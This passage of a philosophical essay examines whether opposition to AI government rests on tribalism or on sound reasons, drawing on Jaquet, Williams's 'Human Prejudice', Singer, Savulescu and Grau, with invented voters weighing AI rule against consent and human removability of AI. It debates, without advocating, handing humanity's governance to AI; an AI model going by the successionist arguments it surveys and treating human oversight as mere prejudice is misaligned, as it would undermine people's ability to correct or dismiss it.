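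Jaquet replies that the evidence against moral judgement in general is much weaker than the evidence against tribalism. Moral judgement may be one use of a general ability to reason, which evolved because it gets things right. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who points out that our ancestors gained nothing from seeing the stars and could do so only because eyes that are useful on Earth also pick up starlight. As for disagreement, people agree about many moral questions, and philosophers disagree about ethics no more than they do about metaphysics or religion.

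The reply is reasonable, but it helps defenders of human government as much as it helps Jaquet. If general reasoning can reach moral truths, it might have led people to the view that they should govern themselves. A critic would then have to show that this belief came from tribalism and not from reasoning.

### Eating meat and caring less about animals

In an earlier paper, *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet attributed the belief that humans matter more to a different cause, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Most people who eat meat think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. They could relieve the discomfort by becoming vegetarians, but many find it easier to decide that animals matter less.

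Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this idea in three online experiments. In the third, they asked participants how often they ate meat, then gave some of them an ethical argument against eating it and others a text about the health benefits of vegetarian diets. Participants then rated nine statements, including one that animals should not have the same rights as humans with comparable mental capacities. In all three experiments, meat-eaters favoured humans more strongly when the text had drawn attention to the harm done to animals.

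A case for animals made people less favourable to them. This shows that dissonance can increase the belief, but not that it is the main cause, as Jaquet wanted to show. He pointed out that the comparison group also ate meat, so they probably felt some dissonance too, and that the 81 vegetarians in the samples on average somewhat disagreed with the statements. Among people who ate meat, however, the correlation between how often they ate it and how much they agreed was only .17, so the two shared about 3 per cent of their variation.

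A study he cites gives better evidence that convenience affects moral judgement. Researchers varied what participants learned about the intelligence of pigs and tapirs. This changed participants' judgements about the moral standing of tapirs, which hardly anybody eats, but not about that of pigs.

### Hill and Bertrand's reply

Hill and Bertrand (2020) suggest in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* that people already believe humans matter more, and that dissonance only strengthens the belief. On a six-point scale, meat-eaters averaged 3.6 to 3.8 without the ethical text and 3.8 to 4.2 with it, while vegetarians averaged about 2.

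They imagine the same study in the United States before the Civil War, with statements that put white people's interests first. Slave owners average 5 after reading a moral argument against owning slaves and 4 after a non-moral one, while non-owners average 2. This would suggest that owning slaves increases racism, but not that it is the main cause, since an average of 2 falls short of complete rejection and the non-owners may still be somewhat racist. The vegetarians may likewise think that human interests should sometimes come first, just as people who would never eat a dog tend to think that dogs matter less than humans.

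An average of 2 might only mean that people dislike choosing the end of a scale. Hill and Bertrand reply that the scale then cannot distinguish mild speciesists from non-speciesists, so it does not support Jaquet's argument either. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, likewise concludes that the discomfort of eating meat may be one reason for the belief, but that Jaquet's findings do not show whether it is the main one.

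Jaquet could claim only that dissonance has some influence on the belief, and that this is enough to weaken it. Hill and Bertrand reply that bad influences play some part in almost every belief. If another process would have produced the belief anyway, the debunker has to show that this process is unreliable too.

### Whether the same reply works against tribalism

Tribalism could be that other process. Vegetarians are human too, so it might explain why some of them would still put humans slightly ahead. But Hill and Bertrand's reply applies here too, because tribalism may have strengthened a belief people already held for some other reason, perhaps a good one.

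Jaquet accepts that this is possible and responds by treating belief as a matter of degree. He counts someone as believing a claim if their confidence in it is above 50 per cent, and he subtracts whatever confidence the bad influences contributed. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that humans matter more. If tribalism contributed 20 points and dissonance 15, she is left with 45 per cent and should give up the belief. If they contributed 10 and 5, she is left with 65 per cent and may keep it, though less confidently. Jaquet thinks the actual remainder is probably below 50 per cent, but he has no measurement of either contribution.

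Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that a faulty process makes a belief unjustified only if it is a main basis for the belief. If its influence is minor, people have a reason to re-examine the belief but need not abandon it. In their view, attempts to debunk many moral beliefs at once tend to fail because few processes are both clearly faulty and highly influential. They count favouritism and prejudice as faulty processes, so tribalism probably qualifies too, but nobody has shown that it is a main basis for the belief that humans matter more.

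The weaker conclusion would still have some force. Jaquet's 2023 chapter criticises philosophers who reject the case for animal equality simply because they are less certain of its premises than they are that humans matter more. If tribalism supplied part of that certainty, they cannot rely on it to reject the case. Anil would have the same problem if his only answer to a supporter of AI government were that he felt sure people should be in charge.

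Tribalism is harder to test than dissonance. Vegetarians gave Jaquet a group with less dissonance about meat, but if tribalism is universal, no group is free of it. Researchers could still compare people who are more or less tribal. They might assign participants to groups by coin toss, measure how strongly each participant favours their own group, and ask a few weeks later how much humans matter compared with animals. If the people who most favoured their arbitrary group also put humans furthest ahead, the first step of Jaquet's argument would have better support. The existing evidence is indirect. Jaquet relies partly on the correlation between speciesism and racism, which was modest in the American sample described earlier and seemed to reflect a general preference for hierarchy.

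### Applying the argument to the future

Jaquet's argument concerns whose interests count, not who decides. A critic can use the same form of argument against the wish for humans to author the future, but must then target a different belief and provide separate evidence about where that belief came from. The table gives two versions.

| | Collective narcissism as the cause | Tribalism as the cause |
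|---|---|---|
| Belief under attack | Humans are superior, or entitled to direct the future | Humans should direct the future |
| Process | Making up for frustrated personal needs through the group's greatness | Favouring whichever group is salient |
| Needs a grievance | Yes | No |
| Who is vulnerable | Ruth | Ruth and Anil |

In the first version, suppose that Ruth feels powerless at work and finds comfort in the thought that humans are entitled to rule. Her position at work is not evidence about who should run civilisation, so if her belief comes from feeling powerless there, it is unjustified.

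The difficulty is showing that it comes from there. *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Are Associated With Different Emotional Profiles* reports that collective narcissism was associated with vulnerable narcissism, a distrustful and neurotic sense of entitlement, in every study that measured both. But according to *Self-Esteem Hypothesis Revisited*, collective narcissism's average relation to self-esteem is close to zero, and the expected link with low self-esteem appears only when researchers control for in-group satisfaction. *Opposite associations of collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction with intergroup aggression* describes what is left after that adjustment as entitlement without a sense of belonging to a valuable group. That does not describe Ruth well, because she is proud of humanity. Guerra et al. (2026) add that there is little experimental evidence about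 what triggers collective narcissism.

This version also does not undermine some of the reasons Ruth might have. If she objects that nobody has consented to a handover, pointing out her need for recognition does not answer the objection, unless that need is the only thing that makes the objection persuasive to her.

The second version applies to Anil, who has no grievance. The participants in the 1973 experiment did not need one either, and their groups, formed by chance, had no past glory to defend. If tribalism works under those conditions, it can influence a man who is calm, generous and glad to be human. Secure identification offers no obvious protection, because it is itself an attachment to an in-group.

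Being friendly towards outsiders does not exempt Anil from Jaquet's argument either. A participant in a minimal group experiment could like the other group and still give his own the larger share. Similarly, Anil could wish AI systems well and still want humans to keep power because humans are his own kind.

This is the most serious objection to the claim that only the defensive attachment can be debunked, because it is consistent with everything psychologists have found about the differences between the two attachments. Better measurement would not remove it. Even if the two-session study proposed earlier supported the distinction, it would show only that securely attached people's opposition to AI government does not depend on humanity's image, and that opposition could still come from tribalism.

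In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson makes an argument of this kind, guessing that recent progress in AI has triggered an instinctive fear of strange and powerful others. His earlier article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) compares such fear to the way people have singled out human groups for suspicion and exclusion. Hanson also argues that AI systems will be humanity's descendants, and that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants. These two arguments are in tension, because if an instinct's evolutionary origin is a reason to distrust it, then natural selection favouring loyalty to descendants is no reason to welcome AI. Some of the fears he discusses are also predictions, for instance that AI will kill people, and evidence about AI systems can support or undermine these whatever first made people afraid.

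Supporters of AI succession can face a debunking argument too. In the 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster but want to see themselves as heroes. He says the idea that AI ought to replace humanity relieves this tension. Hill and Bertrand's reply also applies here, because the tension may have strengthened a view that some builders already held. If both causal explanations are partly right, people on each side should be less confident, and neither side has won the argument.

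### From a trait to one person's belief

A correlation between a trait and a belief does not show that the trait produced the belief in everyone who holds it. Suppose 200 people in a sample of 1,000 are high in collective narcissism, and 160 of them oppose AI government, as do 400 of the other 800. The trait and the opposition then correlate at about .24, which is typical of the studies in this field. Yet 400 of the 560 opponents are not high in collective narcissism. If the high scorers had opposed AI government at the same rate as everyone else, 100 of them would still have opposed it. So even if the trait caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 60 of the 560 opponents.

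Tribalism carries a different risk. If everybody has the tendency, we may wrongly blame it for every belief that favours humans. Self-interest is at least as widespread, and a tenant who thinks landlords should not enter without permission benefits from that rule, but that doesn't show self-interest is her main reason for accepting it. A better test is whether she would still accept the rule if she became a landlord.

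Anil can take a similar test, based on Kumar and May's suggestion to look for like cases that people judge differently. Suppose humans could govern the Atlans' planet better than the Atlans do, but the Atlans would rather govern it themselves. Tribalism would give Anil no reason to object to human rule. If he approves of it, his opposition to AI rule looks like loyalty to his own side. If he thinks the Atlans should decide how they live, even when they decide badly, he is applying a principle of self-government against his own group, and that principle is unlikely to rest mainly on tribalism.

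Even if he passes the test, tribalism might still make him surer of the principle when humans are the ones who would lose power. It might also affect whom he counts among the governed, since AI systems with interests of their own could have a claim to a say.

If Anil passes, the principle justifies his view, and his secure attachment adds no support. Someone with no fondness for humanity could accept the same principle. Defending the attachment itself would require a different kind of argument, such as Bernard Williams's case that loyalty to humanity can be a reason in its own right.

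## Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, three years after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people can be loyal to humanity without believing that humans are superior to anything. If he was right, a secure attachment to humanity need not include a claim of superiority that critics could refute. But it does assume something about what people have reason to do, and critics can challenge that assumption. The best reasons for refusing to hand authority to AI do not depend on this attachment.

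### Important to the universe or important to us

Williams thinks there is no test of cosmic importance for humanity to pass or fail, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter or fail to matter. Many Renaissance writers celebrated humans as the most perfect beings in creation, while Martin Luther thought them wretched and fallen. Williams points out that both views make humanity a central concern of God or the cosmos. He finds a remnant of the same idea in people who contemplate the size of the universe and feel that human activities are absurd, since they suppose that humanity has failed such a test.

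Williams argues that a preference for humans need only express the fact that humans "are more important to us". Some critics of speciesism suppose that anyone with this preference must think humans are more important from every point of view. But a woman can treasure her grandmother's letters without claiming that a museum should want them. Williams is therefore closer to a species-relativist than to an absolutist.

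In his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger objects that this settles less than it seems to. Someone who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as a child's is also judging from a human point of view, and doesn't need a cosmic one either. Hettinger is right. Setting aside the cosmic point of view still leaves two human judgements, and Williams has to show that putting humans first is reasonable.

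### The comparison with racism

Singer's *Why Speciesism is Wrong* describes bias towards our own species as parallel in important respects to the biases behind racism and sexism. On this view, "she's human" would be no better a reason for favouring someone than "he's white".

Williams answers that racism and favouring humans have worked differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom cited race alone but added false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to sustain racism. People who hear that there are human beings in a burning building try to rescue them and feel no need to give a further reason. They could mention that humans have language and literature, but it is hard to see why a capacity for literature should decide whether a creature may be eaten. Williams admits that, despite this difference, favouring humans could still be a prejudice.

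The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks the difference is an accident of history. He argues that a racist could treat race as a basic reason, without any claim about intelligence, and would be no better for it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but Savulescu's imaginary racist is still a problem. If refusing to give further reasons does not excuse the racist, it cannot excuse loyalty to humanity either. Hopster makes a similar objection to the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that it might matter morally whether a pain belongs to a human, since a racist could say the same of a white man's pain.

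Williams's stronger argument is that animals cannot ask anyone to justify how they are treated, so the only question people face about them is how to treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about women or people of colour is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves and he is not listening.

This argument applies poorly to AI. Williams relied on the fact that humans do not have to deal with any other creature that can argue back. Chatbots can now argue with people about how AI should be treated. Whether AI systems care about the answer is disputed, but people can no longer cite an inability to argue as a reason to treat the question as one for humans alone.

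### Aliens who would manage human affairs

Williams saw that his case would change if humans met other beings who could argue with them, and he ended the essay with visitors from space. Hostile invaders raise no difficult moral question, because people would defend themselves. He therefore imagined aliens who are extremely benevolent and reasonable, and moderately good-looking by human standards. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than humans have. They have learned that such societies need to be run, and that too much cultural independence or assertiveness on behalf of one's species makes them unstable. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of their culture.

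Humans then divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters campaign under slogans such as "Defend humanity", which Williams thinks is a moral appeal to loyalty to one's species. He compares them to Basque separatists, who see their cause as moral even though "Basque" is not a moral term. He also thinks people already rely on this loyalty whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They have not needed to name it because no other creature on Earth can appeal to a rival loyalty of its own.

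Williams says only that the resisters' idea is coherent and its merits are open to argument; he does not show that they are right. He warns of the lies and violence that often accompany group loyalty. He also notes that critically minded people tend to distrust such loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate animals but would be subordinate to the managers, which may be why "humans first" sounds worse as a defence of factory farming than as an objection to a handover.

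Williams directs most of his argument at the collaborators. He accepts that they must be right if they judge only by principles that humans and aliens share, and if the aliens' long experience shows that tolerating human prejudices leads to injustice. But the same wise and fair-minded aliens might also conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who objects to that conclusion cannot be sure that the objection is not another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

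Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would decide to remove humanity, but if that were the only way to avoid much greater misery, he would set his tribal instincts aside and accept it. Savulescu replies that self-interest can give people a reason to resist even when morality requires them to give way. As Grau says, this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

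Humans could also reject the aliens' rule without appealing to loyalty or self-interest, on the grounds that the aliens have no authority over people who never agreed to be governed by them. The aliens could accept that principle too, and would presumably want others to respect it if still wiser visitors reached their own planet. Williams allows that shared principles might recommend living apart under a non-aggression pact. But he supposes that the aliens' case for managing humans could prevail once the two species have to live together, and he does not consider a shared principle against ruling without consent. Singer cannot treat such a principle as basic, because he judges actions by their consequences for everyone affected. Many other people who reject favouritism could, so the thought experiment is a much bigger problem for utilitarians than for democrats.

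### How close the aliens are to AI

The alien managers resemble the AI that Scott Alexander would trust to choose humanity's direction. Both are more capable than humans and mean well. But the aliens would also alter people's minds and culture, while an AI could set the national budget without changing either. Some of the horror of Williams's story comes from this painless alteration, so a reader who recoils from the story has not necessarily rejected rule by a superior being.

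The aliens also arrive uninvited, whereas people can decide whether to build an AI that could govern them. Williams tells the reader that the aliens are benevolent, but Teslo doubts anyone could establish that about an AI. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) uses an alien analogy that leaves the aliens' benevolence open. It asks readers to imagine that spaceships are due to reach Earth in 2040, and to consider whether they would prefer the crew to come from a warlike, manipulative civilisation or a compassionate one. Someone who opposes AI rule only because the AI might turn out like the first crew differs from Williams's resisters, because enough reassurance would lead that person to join the collaborators.

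An AI ruler also resembles the ideal observer that some utilitarians appeal to, which Williams criticises elsewhere in the essay. This observer knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks that taking in that much suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both reply that this would follow only if the observer ignored happiness. Grau answers that an observer at all like us would be too tormented for the happiness to be much consolation.

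Williams's answer is plausible for a human mind, but an AI might be able to weigh suffering without feeling any of it, in which case the nightmare would not arise. It seems more important that a governing AI would carry out its verdicts, whereas people are free to ignore those of the ideal observer.

### What counts as a human being

Savulescu's other main objection is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is a matter of chromosomes or of being able to interbreed, and neither matters morally in itself. He thinks what matters is being a person, with capacities such as consciousness and rationality. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects we would not much mind, and concludes that species is not what we care about.

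Grau replies that the relevant idea of a human being is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics. Silicon neighbours who had grown up, gone to work and buried their parents like everyone else would count as human beings in that sense. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reads Patrone as also denying that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind.

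Both sides assume that people would accept the silicon neighbours. The robot experiments give some reason to doubt this, since participants thought less of a shop when an assistant they had taken for human turned out to be a robot. But that robot came from a factory and had no childhood or family, so it was a less sympathetic case than the neighbours.

The everyday concept answers the objection about chromosomes, but it leaves loyalty to humanity without a permanent boundary. The boundary depends partly on whom people recognise as one of their own, and people have often refused that recognition to other people. It could also widen. Today's language models have never had a childhood or lost a parent, but a machine that had lived in a village for fifty years might be a harder case.

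In *Eating meat and eating people* (1978), the philosopher Cora Diamond makes a deeper objection to lists of capacities. She argues that some defences of animal rights are confused about how people relate to one another and to animals. One of her examples is that people do not eat their dead. A corpse cannot suffer or make plans, so its capacities do not explain the custom. Diamond thinks that not treating one another as food is part of what people understand a human being to be. Grau uses the example against Savulescu, who had argued that withdrawing feeding tubes from patients with severe brain damage shows that we value persons and not humans as such. Grau replies that if our practices count as evidence, funerals should count too.

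Jeff McMahan, another philosopher who rejects the appeal to species, has asked whether such practices cast doubt on his theory or his theory casts doubt on them. Diamond's example cannot answer that, because a deeply rooted custom can still be wrong. But it does make it unlikely that regard for humans is only regard for intelligence. An AI that outperformed everyone at mathematics would not earn, by doing so, the regard that people show their dead, though this does not settle who should set taxes.

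### An attachment that claims no superiority

Anil can now defend his attachment in Williams's terms, as a fact about himself. He cares about humans without claiming that they are better than AI systems, so there is no such claim for anyone to debunk.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described attachments of this kind. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, illustrate his view with a family that keeps an old dining table because of the conversations that took place around it, even if they admit that the shop sells better ones. Cohen thought people also have a reason to preserve humans as they are, simply because "they are us". He accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing something we value, though we should still regret the loss. Pugh and colleagues add that this attitude may just be a bias towards whatever already exists.

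Anil's defence covers his feeling but not his acting on it. When he votes against a handover because he is attached to humanity, he assumes that the attachment is a good reason to vote that way. That assumption is a belief, and tribalism might explain why it seems obvious to him. It also goes further than the family's belief about its table, because his vote would affect millions of people who may not share his attachment.

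Williams's general theory of reasons partly protects Anil from debunking. As Grau explains it, a person has a reason to do something only if they could arrive at doing it through sound deliberation from what they already care about, including personal loyalties. On this theory, Anil does not need to have detected an independent fact about humanity's importance, so tribalism cannot have caused him to miss one. The debunker has to ask instead whether Anil would keep his loyalty after sound deliberation, which would include learning where it came from.

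Williams could not dismiss that question, because he asked something similar about racism. He thought racists' reasons were bad partly because they were untrue and partly because they came from a system that they helped to sustain. Humans currently hold power, so the belief that humans should decide also suits those who hold it. That is a reason for Anil to examine the belief, particularly if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. But an attachment he keeps after examining it honestly is much more defensible than one he has never questioned.

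The same theory limits how far Anil can use his attachment to persuade others. Savulescu objects that, on Williams's view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that deliberation can lead people to care about new things. But it may not lead everyone to care about the same things. If Alexander reflected carefully and still felt no loyalty that counted against a benevolent AI, Anil's loyalty would give him no reason to change his vote. To persuade Alexander, Anil would need reasons that do not depend on sharing the attachment.

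### Reasons that hold without the attachment

People who will live under a government should have a say in choosing it and be able to remove it. That principle does not depend on any fondness for humanity.

*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing whether AI models follow written specifications of their behaviour, contains sample answers to the question of whether it would be bad if superintelligent AI took control of human affairs. The answer marked as bad calls attachment to human control "anthropocentric prejudice". The good answer cites human autonomy, resilience and the fact that no single solution is best for everybody because people have conflicting values, but it does not defend the attachment itself.

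These considerations can justify opposition to AI rule, but they do not show that secure attachment has survived debunking. Jaquet argues in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* that a feature can only justify discriminating on the basis of that feature. If consent is what matters, the relevant distinction is between rulers who have it and rulers who do not. An unelected council of human experts would lack consent, while an AI that people had freely authorised and could dismiss might have it. Whether Anil's attachment to humanity is secure is irrelevant in both cases.

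The attachment could still affect how Anil reasons. Someone who does not feel insulted may find it easier to listen to the case for AI government and to notice when the evidence has changed. That would make security useful to Anil, but it would not support his conclusion, just as a juror's calmness may help her follow a trial but is not evidence about the defendant.

Imagining that people consent to AI rule helps show what loyalty to humanity adds to the case against it. Suppose that after years of honest debate 90 per cent of adults vote to give an AI final authority for ever. The principle of self-government is still a strong objection, because the other 10 per cent have not agreed and neither have people who are not yet born. Now suppose instead that the AI's authority lapses every ten years unless voters renew it, and that voters really could take it back. Most of the objection disappears.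 Someone who trusted the AI and still opposed this arrangement would probably be relying on loyalty to humanity, and would need to defend that loyalty directly.

### Whether a species is like a family

Parents' love for their children also evolved, and few people think less of it for that reason. If an evolved origin does not discredit that love, perhaps it does not discredit love of humanity either.

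Jaquet traces family love to a tendency to favour kin rather than to tribalism, but adds that beliefs about special duties to family might also be unjustified, because that tendency evolved too. Many people will doubt the argument if it casts doubt on a mother's belief that she owes her daughter more than she owes a stranger.

His complaint that tribalism produces many false beliefs does not clearly distinguish it from family love either. Parents overrate their children's talents and misjudge who started a quarrel. We correct those beliefs without thinking that the love needs correcting. Anil could likewise give up any flattering belief about humans that the evidence does not support and keep his affection for them.

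It is less clear that the affection gives him special reasons, as a parent's does. Pugh and colleagues imagine a woman who can save either two strangers or her brother from drowning. Many people would allow her to save her brother. Hardly anyone would allow her to save one man instead of two because he was of her own race. The usual explanation is that she has a valuable relationship with her brother but not with everyone of her race. She also has no such relationship with most of humanity, whom she has never met.

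Pugh and colleagues suggest that a shared history could take the place of personal acquaintance. Humans developed their distinctive abilities together, over a biological and cultural past that no other species fully shared. But a newborn took no part in that past and still belongs to the group. If she belongs because she inherits what earlier people made, an AI trained on human writing has inherited a good deal of it too. If she belongs because she descends from them, the shared history adds little to biological kinship, which is the sort of fact Savulescu called arbitrary.

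Even if the history counts, it may not count for much. Pugh and colleagues imagine a permanently unconscious human in one room of Williams's burning building and a benevolent extraterrestrial, with all the capacities of a person, in another. They think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial, and may choose the human only if the human is also a person. On this view, partiality for humanity matters only after more important duties have been met. McMahan, who doubts that species membership matters at all, thinks it could at most justify doing "marginally more" for humans than for others.

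People are also expected to set family feeling aside when they appoint someone to public office. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not make him a judge because he is hers. So even if all humans were one family, that would not be a reason to reserve government for humans.

Another feature of family life, the parents' right to run their own household, fits better. A neighbour who would bring up the children more skilfully still may not take charge, and the parents need not claim to be more skilled than he is, or even to love their children more than he would. This resembles Anil's objection to AI rule, but it appeals to self-government rather than partiality. The right has a limit, since outsiders may step in when parents seriously harm their children. A defender of human government must consider how badly humans would have to govern before the same exception applied to them.

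### Learning that humans are not the ablest

Most people probably have mixed reasons for opposing AI rule. Leila, another invented voter, has five. She then learns from ten years of results in other countries that AI systems plan budgets and run hospitals better than any human official. The table shows what should happen to each of her reasons.

| Leila's reason before | What should happen to it | Why |
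|---|---|---|
| People govern more competently than AI | She should give it up | The evidence contradicts it |
| Humans rank highest and so are entitled to rule | She should give it up if the ranking was about ability | It rested on the first reason |
| An AI might have aims that people would reject | It stays, and may become more pressing | Skill is not goodwill, and an able system with bad aims can do more harm |
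| Nobody should rule people who have not agreed and cannot remove the ruler | It stays, but it now has a cost | The principle was never about ability |
| She is glad to be human and feels loyal to other people | It can stay | It never depended on being the best, though it does not show who should govern |

Leila used to think that self-government required no sacrifice, because she believed that humans governed best anyway. Suppose she now learns that an AI with full control of her country's hospitals would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, and that an AI that elected officials could overrule or switch off would prevent 1,800. Keeping the final say with humans would then lead to 200 more deaths a year than a full handover, not 2,000 as a supporter of the handover might claim. Preventing the other 1,800 deaths is a reason to use AI in hospitals, which she can accept without giving up her principle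 of self-government.

Two hundred lives is still a serious loss, and she may decide it is too great. If officials kept overruling good decisions, so that supervised AI prevented only 500 deaths, the loss would rise to 1,500 lives, and her principle would be much harder to defend. Her opposition should therefore depend more on evidence than it did before, even though her principle has not changed. She also has less reason to oppose AI advice, or AI control of tasks that people can take back.

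Her reaction to the news would also be some evidence of why she was opposed. Williams described how racists produced new justifications once simply pointing to race no longer satisfied anyone. If Leila drops the claim that humans govern best, immediately decides that human mistakes are valuable in themselves, and remains exactly as opposed to every use of AI, her stated reasons probably had little influence on her opposition. If she lets an AI schedule the operations but still wants voters to be able to dismiss it, those reasons probably did influence her.
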